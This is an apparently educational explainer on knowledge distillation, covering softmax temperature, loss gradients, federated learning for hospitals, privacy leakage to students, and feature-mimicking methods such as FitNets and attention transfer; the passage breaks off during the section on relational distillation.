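# Knowledge distillation from neural networks, and its privacy limits when the teacher's training data cannot be shared

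## Teachers, students and the data between them

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to copy the behaviour of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually large, accurate and computationally demanding, though it may also be a group of networks whose answers are averaged. The student is usually small enough to run on a phone or an office computer. It is trained to match the teacher's output for each example, either instead of the correct answer or in addition to it. Engineers use the method mainly to keep most of a large model's accuracy with far less computation.

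To train a student to copy a teacher, someone has to run inputs such as images, sentences or scans through the teacher and record its outputs. The obvious source of inputs is the teacher's own training data, but often nobody is allowed to share it. In federated learning, for example, several parties train a shared network while each keeps its own data, so the party that coordinates the training has no examples to use for distillation.

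Suppose five hospitals each hold chest scans labelled by their own radiologists. The scans may not leave the buildings. A server at a research institute coordinates the hospitals, and the institute wants one small model that any clinic could run on an ordinary computer.

### From scores to probabilities

A classifier is a network that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. For a scan these might be "clear", "benign growth" and "malignant growth". The network passes the pixels through layers of arithmetic, whose adjustable numbers are its weights, and the last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. They can take any value, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

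$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Only the gaps between logits matter to the result. Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014), give the example of one input with logits 10, 20 and 30 and another with −10, 0 and 10. Softmax gives both the same probabilities, so some of what the teacher computed disappears at this step, and for that reason they had their students copy the logits directly. (Distillation often divides the logits by a number, the temperature, before the softmax, which flattens the probabilities.)

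Training needs a measure of error. For classifiers it is nearly always cross-entropy:

$$H(y,q) = -\sum_k y_k \log q_k$$

The $q_k$ are the network's probabilities and the $y_k$ are the target. With an ordinary label, the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so the sum reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. For the scan above, the loss is 0.17 if the scan is clear and 2.17 if it shows a benign growth. Training computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

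Nothing in the formula requires the target to consist of ones and zeros. Put the teacher's probabilities in place of $y$ and the same procedure trains a student to match the teacher. Many papers write the loss instead as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, as Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation*, do:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

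This is zero when the student's probabilities $q$ equal the teacher's $p$, and positive otherwise. For an untrained student that gives each class a probability of one third, and a teacher with the probabilities above, the cross-entropy is 1.10 and the KL divergence is 0.57. The difference of about 0.52 measures the spread in the teacher's own probabilities. Changing the student doesn't affect it, so lowering one loss lowers the other by the same amount.

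### Where the idea came from

An early precedent for copying between networks dates from 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one recurrent network to predict the internal states of another. Present practice descends from *Model Compression* (Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006), which dealt with ensembles, meaning collections of models that vote or average their predictions. Ensembles tend to be more accurate than their individual members, but every prediction requires running all of them. The paper's motivating examples were search engines, which handle huge numbers of queries, and hearing aids, which have very little computing power. Its method was to pass unlabelled data through the ensemble, collect the scores, and train a single network on them. According to a later account by Ba and Caruana, the resulting networks had 1000 times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often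 just as accurate.

Oddly, a small network trained directly on the original labels often could not reach the accuracy it achieved by copying the teacher. It evidently had the capacity, but ordinary training on labels failed to find the solution.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique distillation nine years later, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They too began with ensembles. Running them was "incredibly cumbersome and expensive", Vinyals recalled in Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* (2025). A conference rejected the paper. The Quanta article wrongly dates the idea itself to 2015. Hinton and colleagues credit Caruana's group with pioneering the strategy and present their own method as a more general version.

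The older name, "model compression", now often means shrinking a network that already exists. Pruning sets some of its weights to zero. Quantisation stores the weights less precisely, for instance as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. Distillation leaves the teacher unchanged and trains a separate network, which may have a quite different design. This difference matters for the hospitals because distillation cannot start without inputs, whereas an engineer can round weights or delete the smallest ones without any scans, though the retraining that commonly follows pruning does need data.

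Unlike knowledge distillation, dataset distillation shrinks the training data and leaves the network as it is. *Dataset Distillation* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2018) condensed the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into ten synthetic images, one per digit. A network whose starting weights were known in advance reached 94% accuracy when trained on those ten images, compared with 99% on the full set. With unknown random starting weights, training on 100 synthetic images gave 80%. The technique has also been applied to federated learning, where *Secure Federated Data Distillation* (2025) distinguishes it from the teacher-student method by calling the latter "model distillation".

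### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced both the term federated learning and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. They wrote for phones. The parties that hold data are the clients, here the hospitals, and the coordinator is the server. One round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current weights of the shared network to the clients. With many clients it picks a random fraction of them; with five hospitals it can use all five.
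2. Each hospital trains the network on its own scans for a few passes.
3. Each hospital sends its new weights back. The scans stay where they are.
4. The server averages the weights, counting each hospital in proportion to its number of scans, and the result starts the next round.

In symbols, where client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ examples and returns weights $w^k_{t+1}$:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

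If one hospital holds 6,000 scans and the other four hold 1,000 each, the large hospital's weights make up 60% of the average.

Averaging the weights of two networks does not generally give a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit classifiers on separate samples of 600 images. The average of a pair performed badly when the two classifiers started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either classifier. This is why each round begins by giving every client the same weights. Averaging also requires every client to use the same network architecture.

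The harder problem is non-IID data, where a client's examples are not representative of the whole pool. One of the five hospitals may be a cancer centre where most scans show malignant growths, and another may use a different make of scanner. Each hospital's training then shifts the weights towards values that suit its own patients. Freire, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, a review of 51 studies, describe the result as a global model that oscillates, converges slowly or levels off well below the performance that pooled data would give.

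McMahan and colleagues measured the effect of uneven data with a deliberately extreme split of MNIST over 100 clients, most of which held only two of the ten digits. At one typical setting, the network needed 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 20 when every client held a random mixture. Uneven data does not always slow training. On a task of predicting the next character in Shakespeare, with one client per speaking role, training took 41 rounds with the natural, uneven split and 192 with an artificially balanced one. The researchers guessed that local training was more useful in the uneven split because a few roles had a great many lines.

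Federations of hospitals are smaller than federations of phones. Freire and colleagues say that a federation of institutions usually has 2 to about 100 members, each with a fairly large dataset and strict legal duties. After enough rounds, the server in the example has a good network, but it is exactly as large as the ones the hospitals trained. The server could use this network as a teacher to train the small model, but it would need inputs to do so.

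### Training data, transfer set, test data

Distillation involves three sets of data that are easily confused. The teacher's training data are, in this case, every scan in the five hospitals. The transfer set is the inputs on which the student learns to match the teacher. It needs no labels, because the teacher supplies the targets. Freire and colleagues found that the federated learning literature also calls this set "reference data", "pseudo-data" and "distillation buffer". The test data are used only to evaluate the finished student.

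Test data must stay out of both the teacher's training data and the student's. *Data Laundering* (Mansurov, Sakip and Aji, 2024) showed that a teacher trained on the test questions inflates its student's test score, even if the student's own training data contained none of them.

The transfer set, by contrast, can be the same as the teacher's training data, overlap with it or be entirely separate. For speech recognition, Ba and Caruana had no spare recordings, so they reused the teacher's 1.1 million training points without their labels. For small photographs, they added a million unlabelled images to the teacher's 50,000. They considered reusing training points a handicap, because a teacher tends to overfit them and its outputs then reflect memorised answers. In their account, distillation works best with a very large supply of new inputs. This does little to help the hospitals, because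 new scans from the same wards are as private as the old ones.

Distillation can also work when the transfer set has large gaps. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the MNIST transfer set, though the teacher had trained on 3s. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 3s in the test data correctly. Its learned bias for 3s was much too low, and after they raised it, the student got 98.6% of the 3s right. They chose the size of the increase by its effect on the test data, which somewhat inflates the second figure but doesn't affect the first. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work by Cloud and colleagues in which a student copied only three auxiliary logits of a digit classifier, separate from the ten that stand for digits. It still passed 50% accuracy on MNIST, where guessing gives 10%.

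The choice of inputs also affects how closely the student copies the teacher. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) distinguishes fidelity, the match between student and teacher, from accuracy on new data. Adding synthetic images to a transfer set raised fidelity, but test accuracy fell in one comparison and rose slightly in another, so higher fidelity does not guarantee higher accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that fidelity never reached 100%, but students that matched their teachers more closely gained more from distillation.

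The privacy risk depends on how the teacher's training set relates to the transfer set. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a private teacher set with a harmless transfer set, a harmless teacher set with a private transfer set, and two identical sets, which is common in compression. The server could use public images as its transfer set without any scan leaving the hospitals. Using the hospitals' scans instead would defeat the plan, because they would have to be sent to the server.

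The student could still carry traces of the scans, because the teacher's outputs depend on them. Jagielski and colleagues kept the teacher's and student's training sets separate and removed duplicate images. Even so, for many training examples, an attacker with access only to the student could tell whether the example had been in the teacher's data almost as well as an attacker with access to the teacher. The attack worked best when the two sets were similar, but a server's operator would also want them to be similar to make the student more accurate.

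Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, isolated the effect in a much simpler setting. They randomly assigned points in a plane to three classes, so that a teacher could fit the labels only by memorising them, and trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for 60% of the points. The student recovered about half of the labels for the other 40%. A network trained on the plain labels of the same 60% recovered about 30% of them, roughly what guessing would give. The experiment shows that information about a record left out of the transfer set can still reach the student, but it doesn't give a leakage rate for a hospital, whose scans are not random points.

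## Soft targets: copying the teacher's probabilities

A label gives the student only a scan's correct class, while the teacher's output gives a probability for every class. The probabilities of the wrong classes are also informative. Hinton and colleagues gave the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a good classifier is very unlikely to mistake for a garbage truck and far less likely to mistake for a carrot. The ratios between such probabilities reflect what the teacher has learned about which classes resemble each other. Researchers often call this information "dark knowledge", and a student can learn it by training on the full set of probabilities, the soft targets.

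An accurate teacher, though, often gives incorrect classes probabilities too small to have much effect on the student's training. One handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million for "3" and one in a billion for "7", while another 2 gets the reverse. These probabilities distinguish a 2 that looks like a 3 from a 2 that looks like a 7, but they hardly change the loss because cross-entropy weights each class by its target probability. Ba and Caruana avoided this problem by training the student to copy the teacher's logits instead, while Hinton and colleagues flattened the probabilities.

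### Temperature

To flatten the probabilities, they divided every logit by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the teacher's logit for class $i$, and $T=1$ gives the ordinary softmax. Suppose a teacher looks at one of the hospitals' scans and produces logits of 5 for "clear", 2 for "benign growth" and 0 for "malignant growth":

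| Temperature | Clear | Benign | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.947 | 0.047 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.569 | 0.269 | 0.163 |
| 20 | 0.379 | 0.326 | 0.295 |

The order of the classes is the same at every temperature $T$. At $T=4$ the probability of "malignant" is about 25 times its value at $T=1$, which is large enough to matter in the loss. As $T$ grows further, all three probabilities approach one third.

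The student uses the same temperature as the teacher during training and returns to $T=1$ afterwards. If its probabilities match the teacher's at $T=4$, the differences between its logits match too, so the two networks also give the same probabilities at $T=1$, and the student's predictions are no less confident than the teacher's.

### The loss and its gradient

When the transfer set has correct labels, the student can learn from them as well. The usual loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropies:

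$$L = (1-\lambda)\,H\big(y,\,q(1)\big) + \lambda\,T^2\,H\big(p(T),\,q(T)\big)$$

The first term compares the student's ordinary probabilities $q(1)$ with the label $y$. The second compares the softened outputs of student and teacher, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the first term. A small student usually can't match the teacher exactly, and they found that it helps if the student's errors lean towards the correct answer. Without labels, only the second term remains.

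The factor $T^2$ is still the convention, as *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) notes. The reason for it lies in the gradient, which gives the direction and size of each training step. Write $C$ for the soft cross-entropy without the factor, and $z_i$ for the student's logits. The logarithm of the student's probability for class $k$ is

$$\log q_k = \frac{z_k}{T} - \log \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$$

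Its derivative with respect to $z_i$ is $(1-q_i)/T$ if $k=i$ and $-q_i/T$ otherwise. Multiply each derivative by $-p_k$ and add them up. Because the teacher's probabilities sum to one, the result is short:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}\,(q_i - p_i)$$

Training therefore raises a logit when the student's probability is below the teacher's, and lowers it when the student's is above.

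At high temperatures $z_i/T$ is close to zero, and $e^x$ is roughly $1+x$ for small $x$. Subtracting the average from each network's logits changes none of the probabilities, so assume that both sets of logits sum to zero. With $N$ classes, $q_i$ is then approximately $(1+z_i/T)/N$, and $p_i$ is approximately $(1+v_i/T)/N$. Substituting gives

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{z_i - v_i}{N T^2}$$

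So the gradient shrinks with the square of the temperature. One factor of $1/T$ comes from dividing the logits by $T$, and the other from the flattening, which brings $q$ and $p$ closer together. Multiplying the soft term by $T^2$ cancels both. Without that correction, raising $T$ from 4 to 20 would also cut the teacher's influence relative to the labels by a factor of about 25.

Apart from a constant factor, the last formula is the gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}(z_i-v_i)^2$, the squared error between the two networks' logits. Copying logits, as Caruana's group did, is therefore the high-temperature limit of distillation, but only if each network's logits average zero.

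To see how good the approximation is, give the student logits of 3, 2 and 1 for the same scan. At $T=4$ its probabilities are 0.419, 0.327 and 0.254, and the exact gradient is (−0.0373, 0.0145, 0.0228). For the limit formula, the centred logits are (1, 0, −1) for the student and (2.67, −0.33, −2.33) for the teacher. Dividing the differences by $3 \times 16 = 48$ gives (−0.0347, 0.0069, 0.0278). The signs agree and the first value is 7% too small, but the second is less than half the exact one. A temperature of 4 is not high for logits as large as 5. The next table multiplies the exact gradients by $T^2$ so that the temperatures can be compared:

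| Temperature | Clear | Benign | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.281 | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| 4 | −0.597 | 0.232 | 0.366 |
| 20 | −0.575 | 0.139 | 0.435 |
| High-temperature limit | −0.556 | 0.111 | 0.444 |

The student's centred logit is 1.33 too high for "malignant" and 0.33 too high for "benign". Yet at $T=1$ the larger error gets the smaller correction, because the teacher's probability for "malignant" is close to zero and the student's is also low. Training at low temperatures does little to correct the logits of such classes.

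Matching the teacher's very negative logits may help or hurt the student. The teacher's own training barely constrains these logits, so they could be mostly noise, but they could also hold useful knowledge. Hinton and colleagues found that the answer depended on the student's size. On MNIST, students with at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers did about equally well at any temperature above 8. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked significantly better than higher or lower ones. A student that small apparently does better when it ignores the most negative logits.

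### Digits the student never saw

The teacher in those experiments had two hidden layers of 1,200 units. Hinton and colleagues trained it on all 60,000 MNIST images, shifting them by up to two pixels, and used dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. The teacher made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller network, with 800 units per layer and trained without shifted images or dropout, made 146. When the same small network was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets at $T=20$, it made 74.

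Distillation thus closed about nine-tenths of the gap. The student trained on unshifted images, so whatever it learned about shifted digits came from the teacher's outputs. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the small network that made 146 errors had no protection against overfitting, and dropout or shifted images might have improved it too.

The student that recognised 3s without having seen one needed a correction to its bias for "3", a number that the network adds to that class's logit for every input. Its transfer set contained only other digits, so training had pushed the bias down. Raising it by 3.5 cut the student's errors on the whole test set from 206 to 109.

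In a harsher version, the student trained only on 7s and 8s. It got 47.3% of the test images wrong, which fell to 13.2% after the researchers lowered the biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6, a figure they again chose by test performance. About four-fifths of the test images show other digits, which the student had never seen. Even if all the corrected student's errors were on those digits, it still classified most of them correctly, or about two-thirds of the whole test set.

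The student can do this because the teacher's output for a 7 includes how much that 7 resembles a 1, a 2 or a 9. To reproduce these numbers over thousands of images, the student needs internal features that respond to the shapes of the missing digits. For the hospitals, a server could leave all malignant scans out of the transfer set and still pass on much of what the teacher had learned from them. This is useful when a class is scarce, but it also means that leaving data out does not prevent the student from learning about it. Behrens and Zdeborová found that the transfer of memorised labels depends strongly on temperature.

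The transfer set need not contain any digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes an experiment with auxiliary logits by Cloud and colleagues, in which the student saw only synthetic inputs such as random noise. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) uses a version whose transfer set is 60,000 noise images. The effect is much more fragile than the one with the missing 3, since Cloud and colleagues found that it depended on the teacher and student starting from matching random weights.

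### Speech recognition

Hinton and colleagues also tested distillation on a speech recogniser, a slightly outdated version of the one in Android voice search. The network had 85 million parameters and assigned each short slice of sound, or frame, to one of 14,000 classes. They trained ten copies, starting from different random weights, on about 2,000 hours of English speech, averaged the copies' predictions, and distilled the average into one network of the same size.

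| System | Frame accuracy | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One network trained on labels | 58.9% | 10.9% |
| Average of ten networks | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| One distilled network | 60.8% | 10.7% |

The single distilled network kept 86% of the gain in frame accuracy and took a tenth of the computation to run. It also kept all of the small improvement in word errors.

In a second speech experiment, the researchers trained the student on only 3% of the data, about 20 million frames. With ordinary labels, the network overfitted badly, and they had to stop training when its accuracy peaked at 44.5%. With soft targets from a model trained on all the data, the same network settled at 57.0% without early stopping, about two points below the network trained on the full set. The soft targets evidently passed on much of what the teacher had learned from the other 97%.

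### Why soft targets help

Hinton and colleagues attributed the benefit of soft targets to the information they carry about similarities between classes, and also mentioned that they make gradients vary less between examples. Later researchers argued that soft targets work largely as regularisation, meaning changes to training that discourage overfitting. These explanations are compatible, so the experiments mostly measure how much each contributes.

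Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) tested the role of class similarity in *Born-Again Neural Networks*. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and gave the student the same design as the teacher, so any gain had to come from the targets. One network had an error rate of 17.69% when trained on labels, and its student had 16.69%. The researchers then shuffled the teacher's probabilities among the wrong classes, so that the probability meant for "otter" might be assigned to "tractor". A student trained on these shuffled targets still did better than the teacher, with an error rate of 17.43%. Across four network sizes, shuffled targets preserved between about a quarter and three-fifths of the gain. Knowing which wrong classes are plausible therefore accounts for only part of the benefit.

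The case for regularisation starts from label smoothing, a simple technique that needs no teacher. It takes a small share $\alpha$ of the probability away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$y'_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Replacing the $1/K$ in label smoothing with the teacher's probability for class $k$ gives the target for distillation at $T=1$. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) concluded that distillation is a learned form of label smoothing, and they tested the idea with deliberately bad teachers. MobileNetV2, a small network, scored 68.38% on CIFAR-100 when trained on labels alone. A fully trained teacher raised this by 2.67 points. A teacher trained for only one pass through the data, with 15.48% accuracy, raised it by 2.27 points.

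The result with the weak teacher is less conclusive than it looks, because guessing would give 1% and a network at 15% has probably learned something crude about which classes look alike. Their other test avoids this problem by using targets written by hand. They gave the correct class 0.99, shared the rest equally among the other classes, and then softened the targets at a temperature of 20 or more. At $T=20$ the correct class gets about 1.6% and every other class about 1%. These targets contain no information about which classes are similar, but they improved MobileNetV2 by 2.50 points, compared with 0.94 for ordinary label smoothing.

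Training a teacher with label smoothing can improve the teacher but make its soft targets less useful to a student. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found this on MNIST in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* A teacher trained with dropout had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. With label smoothing in place of dropout, the teacher's error rate fell to 0.59%, but the student's rose to 0.91%. Label smoothing pushes all examples of a class into a tight cluster, equally far from every other class. The teacher still classifies well, but its outputs no longer distinguish a 2 that resembles a 3 from a 2 that resembles a 7.

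Later results mostly agree. In *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (2021), a teacher trained with label smoothing reached 76.55% accuracy but produced worse students than a 75.61% teacher trained without it. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation via Cross-Entropy* (2022) reports an exception in which a label-smoothed teacher helped the student considerably. The soft loss in that case used only the teacher's probability for the correct class, so it didn't use the similarities between classes that smoothing destroys.

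Label smoothing and distillation also affect the student's confidence differently. *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (Sultan, 2023) measured the entropy of a language model's predictions, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. On a paraphrase-recognition task, the entropy was 0.11 after ordinary training, 0.69 after label smoothing and 0.05 after distillation from a larger model. The pattern held on all four tasks tested. When the smaller model was the teacher, the larger student usually became less confident than with ordinary training, though much more confident than with label smoothing. A student evidently takes on its teacher's level of confidence, whereas label smoothing always lowers the student's confidence.

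Three of Sultan's tasks have only two classes, so each example has a single wrong class and there are no similarities among wrong classes to learn. Distillation still raised accuracy on these tasks by 0.7 to 1.0 points. He ran each experiment with one random seed, so gains this small are weak evidence. But they fit an explanation based on individual examples, in which the teacher's confidence in the correct class indicates how hard each example is. In *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020) showed mathematically that, on average, distillation enlarges the gradient for examples where the teacher is more confident in the correct class.

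They then built artificial targets that each contained only part of the teacher's output. One version kept the teacher's probability for the correct class of each example and spread the remainder evenly. Another kept only the general similarities between classes, which are the same for every example of a class. The table gives the student's accuracy on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes:

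| Training targets | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 72.51% | 76.34% |
| Label smoothing | 73.87% | 76.83% |
| Class similarities | 74.30% | 76.95% |
| Confidence on each example | 75.08% | 77.00% |
| Similarities and confidence | 75.24% | 77.17% |
| Teacher's full output | 75.94% | 77.49% |
| Teacher's largest probabilities only | 76.17% | 77.85% |

Label smoothing alone gives about two-fifths of the full gain on both datasets. Adding the teacher's confidence on each example raises that to three-quarters on CIFAR-100 and somewhat over half on ImageNet. The combined targets still give a smaller gain than the teacher's full output, probably because they treat every image of a 2 as equally similar to a 7. The targets in the last row keep the 25 largest of 100 probabilities on CIFAR-100, or the 500 largest of 1,000 on ImageNet, and spread the rest evenly. These targets do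 best, which suggests that the smallest probabilities are mainly noise.

Whether confidence or class similarities help more also depends on the data. Tang and colleagues generated artificial datasets in which they controlled how similar the classes were. With unrelated classes, targets based on confidence alone gave 57.05% accuracy, compared with 55.97% for the teacher's full output and 51.90% for similarities alone. With the most similar classes in their main comparison, similarities alone gave 57.20% and confidence alone gave 56.25%.

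### Less noise in the gradient

The gradient-variance explanation starts from the fact that labels are partly random. Suppose that 70% of the scans with a certain appearance are malignant and 30% are benign, and that the student already gives "malignant" a probability of 0.7. With ordinary labels, the gradient on that logit is −0.3 for each malignant scan and +0.7 for each benign one. These gradients average to zero, but each scan still pushes the student away from the correct probability. With a soft target of 0.7, the gradient is zero for every scan.

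Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) showed in *A statistical perspective on distillation* that a teacher that supplied the true class probabilities would lower the variance of the student's loss, and that a real teacher helps to the extent that it approximates them. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to choosing a teacher. Confidence that is right on average is not enough either. Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing brought a network's confidence much closer to its accuracy but made the network a worse teacher.

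Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) proved in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* that distillation and ordinary training reach the same solution for a family of simple models that includes linear and logistic regression. Distillation reaches it with less variance, and this advantage grows as the labels become more random. They saw the same pattern when they distilled GPT-2 medium, a language model, into the smaller version of GPT-2. Distillation took fewer steps than ordinary training to reach a given loss, and the difference was largest on text that was hardest to predict.

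On this account, distillation speeds up training without improving the final model, which doesn't fit the lasting accuracy gains that Hinton's and Furlanello's groups found. The theorems assume a loss with a single best solution, but a deep network has many, and the targets may affect which one training reaches. For finite datasets, the theorems also assume that teacher and student learn from the same examples, but in the speech experiment with 3% of the data, the teacher had learned from about 33 times as many examples as the student.

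Lower variance doesn't explain high temperatures either. If the teacher's probabilities at $T=1$ are good estimates, softening one from 0.947 to 0.569 makes it worse. Many networks are overconfident, so some softening can improve the estimates, but Müller and colleagues needed a temperature of only 1.9 to correct an overconfident network on CIFAR-100, far below the 20 that worked on MNIST. Statistical accounts usually apply no temperature to the student, and *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that they don't justify this omission.

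In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) examined the networks' internal features and found signs of both regularisation and copying. On CIFAR-100, networks trained on labels used about 71 features per image, distilled students of the same design about 60, and their teachers 59. The students also shared 170 features with the teachers, compared with 96 for the networks trained on labels. The teacher's class similarities correlated at 0.85 with the mistakes of a small network trained without any teacher, and therefore much of this knowledge reflects the dataset itself.

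Nearly all these comparisons used a complete training set with correct labels, the situation most favourable to regularisation. Label smoothing and Yuan's hand-written targets both require the correct class of each input. They could not have taught a network to recognise a 3 from images of other digits, and they would not work for a server that had only unlabelled public images. On such a server, the student can learn about the diagnoses only from the teacher's outputs.

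## Feature mimicking: copying the teacher's internal activations

A teacher computes its probabilities through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations or features. Feature mimicking trains the student to reproduce some of these features as well as, or instead of, the final probabilities. A teacher produces far more features than probabilities. For one photograph from CIFAR-100, ResNet-50, a common teacher, gives 100 probabilities, but its last layer before the classifier gives 2,048 features, and a middle layer can give more than 100,000.

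In most image networks, these features come from convolutional layers. Such a layer slides many small filters over the image. Each filter measures how strongly each spot matches one pattern, producing a grid of numbers called a channel. For a chest scan, the soft targets give the student three numbers about the whole image, while the features also show where the teacher detected each pattern.

### FitNets

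Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, wanted students that were thinner than their teachers but deeper, and such networks were hard to train at the time. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a "hint" layer in the teacher and a "guided" layer in the student, each near the middle of its network.
2. Put a regressor, a small extra layer, on top of the guided layer to convert its output to the size of the hint layer's.
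3. Train the regressor and the student's layers up to the guided one to reproduce the teacher's hint.
4. Remove the regressor and train the whole student on labels and soft targets, as in ordinary distillation.

The loss in step 3 is half the squared distance between the two sets of activations:

$$L_{\text{hint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| u(x) - r(v(x)) \big\|^2$$

Here $u(x)$ is the hint layer's output for input $x$, $v(x)$ is the guided layer's output, and $r$ is the regressor. The regressor is convolutional because connecting every input to every output would require far more weights. Converting 64 channels of 8 by 8 numbers into 192 channels of the same size would require about 50 million weights that way, compared with 12,288 for a convolution that works on one position at a time.

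For CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset related to CIFAR-100, the teacher had five layers and about 9 million parameters. The student had 19 layers and about 2.5 million parameters, and its 11th layer was trained to reproduce the activations of the teacher's second layer. The student reached 91.61% accuracy, compared with 90.18% for the teacher. On CIFAR-100, the student reached 64.96% and the teacher 63.54%.

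The student's extra depth probably accounts for part of that lead. In a comparison that isolates the effect of hints, they raised a seven-layer student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.45% to 90.1%. On MNIST, a student with 30,000 parameters had an error rate of 1.9% with labels alone and 0.65% with soft targets. Adding hints lowered it to 0.51%, a reduction of about a fifth.

Hints mattered more for making deep networks trainable. With a budget of 30 million multiplications per image, ordinary training failed beyond five layers and training with soft targets failed beyond seven, but training with hints succeeded at 13. This advantage has since shrunk because, as Zagoruyko and Komodakis note in *Paying More Attention to Attention* (2016), later designs such as residual networks made very deep networks trainable by other means.

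### Features have no fixed coordinates

Unlike a loss on output probabilities, the squared distance between features can be large even when the student computes exactly what the teacher computes. Suppose a teacher's layer outputs the features (2, 1) and the next layer multiplies them by the weights (3, 1), which gives 7. A student with both pairs rotated by 90 degrees, to (−1, 2) and (−1, 3), also gets 7, but the squared distance between its features and the teacher's is 10.

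A regressor can learn to undo such a rotation, but it can also lower the loss without the student learning anything. Balachandran and Prashant (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs*, froze a student and trained only the regressor. The loss still fell from 0.175 to 0.0073, because the regressor moved towards an output of zero. They prevented this by scaling the features at each position to the same length.

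Later methods discard part of the teacher's features, and with it some or all of the dependence on coordinates.

### Attention transfer

Zagoruyko and Komodakis had the student copy only where in the image the teacher's activations are strong. (Their "attention" is unrelated to the attention layers of language models.) At each position, they squared the activations and added them up over the channels:

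$$F(A) = \sum_{c} |A_c|^2$$

$A_c$ is the grid of channel $c$, so $F(A)$ is a single grid. They scaled each map to length one and added the distance between the student's map and the teacher's, at several pairs of layers $j$, to the ordinary loss:

$$L_{AT} = L_{\text{label}} + \frac{\beta}{2} \sum_j \left\| \frac{F(A_S^j)}{\|F(A_S^j)\|} - \frac{F(A_T^j)}{\|F(A_T^j)\|} \right\|$$

If two of the teacher's channels have activations of 3 and 4 at some spot and the student's have 5 and 0, both maps have the value 25 there, the sum of the squared activations. The map discards which channels responded, and the scaling discards how strong the layer's activations were overall. A thin student can't reproduce hundreds of channels, but it can be active in the same places. In a face-recognition network, for example, the middle layers were most active around the eyes, nose and lips.

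Zagoruyko and Komodakis tested four teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-10, and in all four, copying the teacher's attention maps gave a lower error rate than copying its full activations. In one pair, the student's error rate was 8.77% with labels alone, 8.51% with full activations, 7.93% with attention maps and 7.41% with soft targets. Soft targets also gave lower error than attention maps in a second pair, but attention maps did better in the two pairs where a 40-layer teacher taught a 16-layer student.

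On ImageNet, attention transfer cut a student's error rate from 30.4% to 29.3%. Soft targets didn't help there, but the researchers had reused their settings from CIFAR. Tang's group later gained over a percentage point on ImageNet with soft targets, so the settings probably explain the earlier failure.

### Distances between examples

Relational distillation copies how the teacher arranges examples relative to each other. Park, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation*, measured the distance between the teacher's features $t_i$ and $t_j$ for two examples, and divided it by $\mu$, the average distance in the current batch:

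$$\psi_D(t_i, t_j) = \frac{1}{\mu}\,\| t_i - t_j \|$$

The student computes the same quantity from its own features, and training penalises the difference. A second loss compares angles. For three examples it takes the angle at $t_j$ between the lines to $t_i$ and $t_k$:

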